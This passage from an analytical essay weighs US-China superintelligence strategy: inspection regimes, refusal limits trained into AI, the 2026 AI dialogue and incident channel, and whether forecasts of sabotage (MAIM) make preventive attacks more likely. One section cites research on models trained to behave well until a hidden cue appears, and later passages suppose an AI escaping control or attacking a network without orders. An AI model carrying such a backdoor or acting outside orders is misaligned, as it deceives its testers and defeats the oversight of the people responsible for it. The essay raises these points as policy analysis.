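He expects any such system to face a conflict between openness and secrecy, because the more inspectors see, the more they learn about how a lab works and where it is vulnerable. This is an acute problem for a country worried about sabotage, since rivals could use detailed information about where its computing is to choose targets. Chips that use cryptography to prove what they have been used for, without revealing how a model was trained, could ease the conflict. Some doubt would remain, and opponents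 of the agreement in each country could use it to demand more access.

Daley also sees that a country which expects its lead to become a lasting monopoly has little reason to allow inspections. Inspection therefore appeals most to governments that have given up on dominance or never believed in it. Hendrycks and Khoja would use the threat of sabotage to persuade the leader to accept inspection. Abecassis finds this circular, because a rival must know what a project is doing before it can threaten to punish it. He suggests that the rival might have to make a threat unrelated to AI to get its inspectors in, which he thinks has no precedent.

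Even if perfect inspection proved that the United States had no hidden project, it could not show what a future president would do with a superintelligence that everyone knew about. In some cases, inspection could make China more afraid by confirming that the Americans were as far ahead as China had suspected.

### Limits built into the AI itself

Engineers might train a superintelligence to refuse orders to attack China or overthrow its government. Katzke and Futerman wanted a similar refusal of unconstitutional orders at home. Unlike a treaty, such a limit could still restrain American leaders after they had won.

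China would first have to be sure that the limit was real. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave well until a hidden cue appeared, so Chinese testers could not rely on good behaviour in a demonstration. They would need deep access to the model, and probably to the data and code that produced it. That access would greatly help China build its own. The testers would also want to know that no second copy existed without the limit.

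The American government could remove the limit later by retraining the model. Engineers could try to make that impossible, but then they could not correct their own mistakes, which could still harm China even if American orders no longer could. The two governments could instead share control, so that any change to the system would need both to agree. That might solve the commitment problem, if engineers knew how to build such a system, but the United States would no longer have a one-sided lead.

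### Mazarr's alternative to threats

Mazarr tries to reduce the need for trust. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project on threats to stability in the race towards AGI, he argues that superintelligence will come from "a thousand incremental steps" and will reach some fields long before others. He thinks biology and military strategy are too complicated for intelligence alone to master quickly, and new inventions will still have to be tested and manufactured. If he is right, no country will reach a point where it can impose its will on the rest, and China will have less to fear if American promises turn out to be false.

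He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and the United States would support this by being open about its own policy and restrained in how it used new AI capabilities. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, which he thinks will come to matter more than intelligence on foreign armies, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Most of all, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society resilient enough that an attacker could not expect to escape retaliation.

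Mazarr does not expect the promises to achieve much on their own, because the two governments trust each other too little. Restraint that China can observe is better evidence than a promise. If the United States gained a powerful new cyberweapon and did not use it to coerce anyone, Beijing would learn something about the present administration, though less about later ones.

The proposal depends heavily on progress being slow and uneven. An uneven advance could still be decisive if it came first in a field such as hacking, where one country might disable much of the other's defences before its own factories had built anything new. Mazarr accepts that leaders could act on a mistaken belief in a sudden breakthrough. He thinks Chinese experts do not hold that belief for now, but *Qiushi*'s November warning about an "intelligence explosion" suggests that some people in the Party may be starting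 to share it. If AI could suddenly begin improving itself rapidly, accepting his promise would mean that China held back from striking when it had the most to lose by waiting.

A dominance advocate can borrow Mazarr's methods but not his goal. Mazarr wants the United States to stay level or ahead without frightening China into an attack, and his reasons for thinking this is possible are also reasons to think nobody can achieve lasting dominance.

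### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI risk. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a dialogue through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

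Both governments published the result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the same dialogue and channel but calls their subject "super intelligence", which is the wording Lonergan quotes. The difference seems to be in vocabulary and does not show that China agreed to discuss superintelligence specifically.

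Lonergan regards these as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. They include no enforcement or verification and do not restrain AI development in either country. China's separate account of the meeting added that people must keep AI under human control. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

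Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, and China's account repeated that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

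None of the published commitments mentions sabotage of AI projects. Neither government has publicly promised to leave the other's data centres alone, as Mazarr proposes, or to stop short of an intelligence recursion, and neither has agreed to inspections. The incident channel could help Washington explain itself if an AI system attacked a Chinese network without orders, and the military memorandum could help after a collision or a misread missile launch. Neither measure would do much about deliberate sabotage, because the government responsible would not want to report it. Requiring humans to take part in military decisions would not prevent sabotage either, because a human could order it.

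## Does predicting sabotage make it more likely?

Predicting that China will have to sabotage American AI could help cause the attacks, because Chinese officials who read this repeatedly may come to believe it. The prediction might persuade leaders that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate everyone else. It might also make bombing a data centre seem legitimate, or lead armed forces to make preparations that look like the start of an attack.

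Dominance advocates have reason to like this argument, because it partly blames their critics for the danger. But the claims behind it come mostly from people who do not seek dominance, such as Wildeford, Delaney, and several RAND researchers.

### RAND's study of preventive attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI could tempt governments into war. They defined AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. They assumed that rapid progress would continue, to concentrate on the politics. They then listed the factors that push a government towards a preventive attack and applied the list to three scenarios.

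Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the four factors in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025):

- what kind of shift in the balance of power the government expects
- how well the possible attacks would work
- what those attacks would cost
- whether the government thinks conflict with its rival is coming anyway, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The study found that war was unlikely in absolute terms. A preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever builds it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a government that is behind can hope to catch up and has less reason to attack.

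If the odds depend on what leaders believe, a forecast that changes their beliefs can change the odds. But Burdette and Demelash reasoned from scenarios and did not observe how leaders behave. RAND exercises in which participants worked out how the American government should respond to AGI provide a little evidence of behaviour. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give the first country an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, one that bypassed the government's usual procedures. But an aggressive response need not be an attack, and people who already favour bold action may find it easier to believe in a winner-takes-all race.

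The study also found that a government is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this result. One possible reason is that only a country with AGI would know what AGI could do. The preventive-sabotage objection therefore describes the less likely case. In the more likely one, the United States would already have AGI and would attack China to stop it from catching up.

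A dominance advocate can cite this as evidence that a bid probably would not provoke a Chinese attack, but would then have to explain how the United States could keep its monopoly without attacking anyone. The low probability also applies only to war, so it is weak evidence about hacking and other covert sabotage, which a government may carry out because it does not expect a war to follow.

### How a change of belief affects the decision to attack

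In the earlier example, a rival that put its chance of being dominated at 50% had no reason to fire missiles. If forecasts raised that estimate to 90%, the rival would expect a missile strike to do it more good than harm.

Forecasts could also strengthen the fourth factor in the RAND study, the belief that conflict is coming anyway. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that if states are rational and do not cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". Suppose a Chinese leader concluded from this that war with the United States had a 50% chance of happening whatever China did. There would then be a 50% chance that a war following a Chinese strike would only replace a later one, so the strike would seem half as harmful to China.

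| What the rival believes | Net value of a missile strike | Net value of covert sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Domination is 50% likely | −15 | 7 |
| Domination is 90% likely | 9 | 15 |
| Domination is 50% likely, and so is war in any case | 7.5 | 8.5 |

Covert sabotage is the better choice in every row, so the forecasts are most dangerous if good security has ruled it out.

One paper forecasting decisive advantage should not raise a careful official's confidence in that forecast from 50% to 90%. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a think tank would publish the forecast if it were true, and a 40% chance if it were false, since alarming papers attract attention either way. An official who started at 50% should move to 60%. It would take six such forecasts, made independently, to get past 90%, but American papers on superintelligence borrow heavily from one another.

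Spending is stronger evidence than writing because it costs more to fake. Suppose Congress were nine times more likely to fund a crash programme if superintelligence would be decisive than if it would not. News of the funding should then raise the same official's confidence that it would be decisive from 50% to 90% in one step. Real officials are less consistent than this, and a vivid story might frighten them more than a budget. But a government that wanted to avoid alarming China would do better to be careful about its own programmes than to worry about what academics publish.

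### Can building superintelligence be an act of war?

Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM would hold only if governments started treating frontier training runs or the building of large data centres as acts of war. Governments now regard both as legitimate business. Rendall and colleagues similarly find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something "ostensibly harmless", though they think either country might risk war to avoid a decisive disadvantage.

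Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to stop seeing a bid for dominance as harmless. When the RAND critics called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive, Hendrycks and Khoja answered that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". They wrote that the bid itself was unilateral and coercive, and that others could consider it an act of war. Their claim covers only the pursuit of total dominance, not every large training run, so it is narrower than the change that Wildeford and Delaney described. But an outsider might have trouble telling a bid for total dominance from any other large training run.

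International law gives their claim little support, because research that might make a country too powerful in a few years is neither an armed attack nor an imminent one. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence against an armed attack, and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to begin.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that norms adapt to strategic realities, and that the idea of mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The raids on Iraq and Syria are some evidence that norms adapt. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's destruction of Osiraq in 1981, but few governments complained when Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. However, Syria had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to build nuclear weapons and had hidden the reactor from inspectors, whereas the United States has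 signed no treaty against building superintelligence. As Wildeford and Delaney note, a country the treaty does not recognise as a nuclear power crosses a clear line just by building a bomb.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that fear of international condemnation apparently did not deter attacks on nuclear programmes, so a new norm might make little difference to Beijing's willingness to strike. It might have more effect on the response to a strike. If American strategists had spent years calling the race to superintelligence an act of war, a president would find it harder to rally allies after an attack on an American project. If this cut the chance that a missile strike would lead to war from 30% to 20%, the strike would break even for a rival that thought domination only 50% likely, with no change in its beliefs about AI.

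The norm would also apply to China. Chinese leaders might hesitate to make a bid for superintelligence if they thought the world would excuse an attack on it. Hendrycks and Khoja are counting on this effect, which works only if both governments accept the norm.

### Preparations that look like an attack

Delaney lists several policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. One is to make China more aware of and concerned about the risks of racing, which deliberately uses the first of the three mechanisms. Another is to draw up war plans in advance, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to halt a rival's AI project.

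The second policy has a purpose, because a government without plans might do nothing or improvise something far too violent. But the plans would require spies, access to foreign networks and perhaps new weapons, and a rival could discover these without learning the circumstances in which the government would use them. If Chinese engineers found American malware in the power supply of an AI data centre, they could not tell whether the United States planned to use it against an intelligence recursion, in a war over Taiwan or to protect an American monopoly.

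A missile buildup would be even harder to explain. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If China took MAIM seriously, it might build a large force of long-range conventional missiles to gain that ability. American commanders would see that the same missiles could also destroy their bomber bases.

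Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly ready to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Each government's fear of attack can increase the other's. Suppose each would put the chance of attack at 10% if its rival felt safe, and adds half a percentage point for every point in its rival's own estimate. Both estimates will settle at 20%. If an alarming forecast raises the starting figure from 10% to 15%, they will settle at 30%, so a five-point increase becomes a ten-point one. If each government added 0.8 points instead of half a point, the same forecast would raise both estimates from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but in examples like these, a forecast's effect depends heavily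 on how strongly each government reacts to the other's fear.

Spy agencies can make this worse by finding what their leaders have told them to look for. In 1981 the KGB ordered its officers abroad to report signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear first strike. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for Britain, later recalled that his colleagues in London sent Moscow the alarming reports it had asked for, even though they did not believe them. A Chinese spy agency ordered to look for an American bid for dominance could produce alarming reports in the same way.

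### Would governments see the danger anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that their forecasts make sabotage much more likely. They write that many analysts in the American national security establishment already understand the strategic importance of AI, and that Chinese analysts probably do too. National security agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. AI companies also discuss their plans in public, so Chinese officials don't need deterrence theorists to learn about them. As an example, Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on what might follow if AI could do ten years of research in a year or a month.

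Root's simplest game gives them some support, since its two countries sabotage each other without anyone publishing a forecast. But players in a game already know what the prizes are worth, whereas real leaders have to be convinced. The analysts who understand AI may not be the people who decide whether to attack.

Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction. They note that this complacency may reduce the risk of preventive war, but may also lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI escaping control. Clark calls the choice facing people who advise governments a trap, because informing leaders about powerful AI seems obviously right, yet the RAND study suggests that well-informed leaders might be more likely to attack.

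Keeping quiet about superintelligence would be a poor way to keep the peace, because leaders would eventually learn about it anyway. If they first took it seriously when recursive AI self-improvement was already under way in the United States, they would have little time to check the evidence or negotiate. What leaders are told may matter more than whether they are warned. If they hear that the winner will rule the world, each government has a reason to race or to attack the leader. Hearing that any superintelligence might escape control would give both a reason to stop, although each would also have a motive to sabotage the other if talks failed.

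Supporters of deterrence also argue that threats are safer when governments state them, because a government that doesn't know what will provoke its rival may provoke it by accident. In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps likewise argues that ambiguity before AGI raises the risk of miscalculation.

Stating a threat does not always deter the other side. In early October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that divided Korea. Officials in Washington thought he was bluffing, and Chinese troops entered the war within three weeks. The warning might have worked if Zhou had given it to the Americans directly and they had believed it, which is the kind of communication Hendrycks and Khoja want. But an American paper predicting Chinese sabotage cannot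 make a threat on China's behalf, as Zhou could. It may simply show Chinese readers what Americans already expect them to do.

A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the United States makes a bid for dominance and a 20% chance that China would respond with missiles. The overall chance of a missile attack is then 10%. If a forecast doubled the chance of a missile response to 40% but cut the chance of a bid to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 8%. If it cut the chance of a bid only to 30%, the overall chance would rise to 12%. The forecast therefore makes an attack less likely only if it reduces the chance of a bid by a larger factor than it raises the chance of a missile response.

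### What talk of dominance teaches rivals

People who want American dominance also tell China that superintelligence will be decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues compared a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War to make the same point. A Chinese reader could conclude from either that falling behind means defeat. Of these writers, only Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to try for such a lead.

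Dominance advocates who blame MAIM for frightening China therefore have a worse problem, because they recommend creating the danger to China that they describe. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could afterwards either intimidate Beijing into accepting American safety rules or disarm and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. A cautious official in Beijing would probably give more weight to his passages about military superiority than to his proposed promise of non-interference.

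People in government and industry talk this way too. Rendall and colleagues cite the Trump administration's stated aim of "global AI dominance" and an August 2026 essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which mentions "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". These speakers can act on what they say, so China can learn more about American intentions from their statements than from a think tank's forecast. The statements are also relevant to the fourth factor in the RAND study, because a country that seeks permanent dominance seems likely to make excessive demands once it is dominant.

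Fear could also lead China to race harder instead of attacking. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. American advocates would then have helped to create the competitor they cite as a reason for urgency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also report the argument that talk of a race creates mistrust, which makes both countries miss chances to cooperate on AI.

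An advocate could reply that the United States should pursue dominance and stop talking about it. That would be hard in a democracy, because a crash programme would need money from Congress. The arguments most likely to persuade Congress are that the prize is decisive and that the lead could last for ever, and these are also the arguments that would most alarm China. Chinese intelligence might discover a secret programme anyway, and the secrecy would then look like proof of hostile intent.

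Supporters of MAIM face a similar difficulty. They need American leaders to believe in Chinese sabotage and Chinese leaders to fear an American intelligence recursion, but they can't control how far either side will take the idea. Two of the original paper's three authors also have careers that could make Beijing suspicious. Eric Schmidt chaired a congressional commission on AI and national security. Alexandr Wang joined Meta to lead its work on superintelligence three months after the paper appeared. A Chinese analyst might read the paper more as a notice that the United States meant to sabotage Chinese AI than as a plea for restraint.

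### How to tell whether a forecast caused an attack

If China attacked an American data centre in 2028, this would not show that Hendrycks and colleagues had influenced the decision by predicting sabotage in 2025. Rapid progress in AI could have led American strategists to predict sabotage and Chinese leaders to carry it out, even if neither influenced the other.

The Volt Typhoon hackers were inside some American networks years before Aschenbrenner's manifesto or the MAIM paper appeared, so neither can have caused those intrusions. This suggests that China prepares to disrupt American infrastructure without needing a theory of superintelligence. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres came a year after the MAIM paper, so the paper could have influenced them. But Iran was already at war, and its Fars news agency gave a wartime reason for the strikes.

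Chinese military and policy writing would be better evidence than timing, especially papers written for planners rather than foreigners. A citation of MAIM would show only that the writer had read about it, perhaps as an example of American hostility. The evidence that MAIM had influenced Chinese planners would be stronger if they adopted its distinctive features, such as treating fully automated AI research as the trigger for sabotage or ranking their responses on a similar escalation ladder. If they instead cited the congressional commission's Manhattan Project proposal, that would suggest American plans for dominance were the cause. If they mainly cited the performance of American models, they might well have reached the same conclusion even if nobody had written about MAIM or a Manhattan Project.

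The limited evidence on Chinese opinion suggests that the forecasts have not yet had much effect. Mazarr judged, at least six months after the MAIM paper appeared, that Chinese experts did not expect a sudden, decisive American breakthrough. But he was summarising other people's reports of what experts think, and military planners may think differently.

*Qiushi*'s later warning about an "intelligence explosion" isn't evidence of MAIM's influence either. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965, and the warning was about loss of control rather than American conquest.

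If Chinese officials ever debate whether to attack an American AI laboratory, the secret records of that debate would be the most useful documents, because they might show whether the officials were responding to American forecasts of sabotage, American boasts about dominance, or the AI systems themselves. Historians had to wait more than thirty years for the papers that showed how seriously the United States had considered bombing China's nuclear sites, and the Chinese Communist Party's archives are much harder to access.
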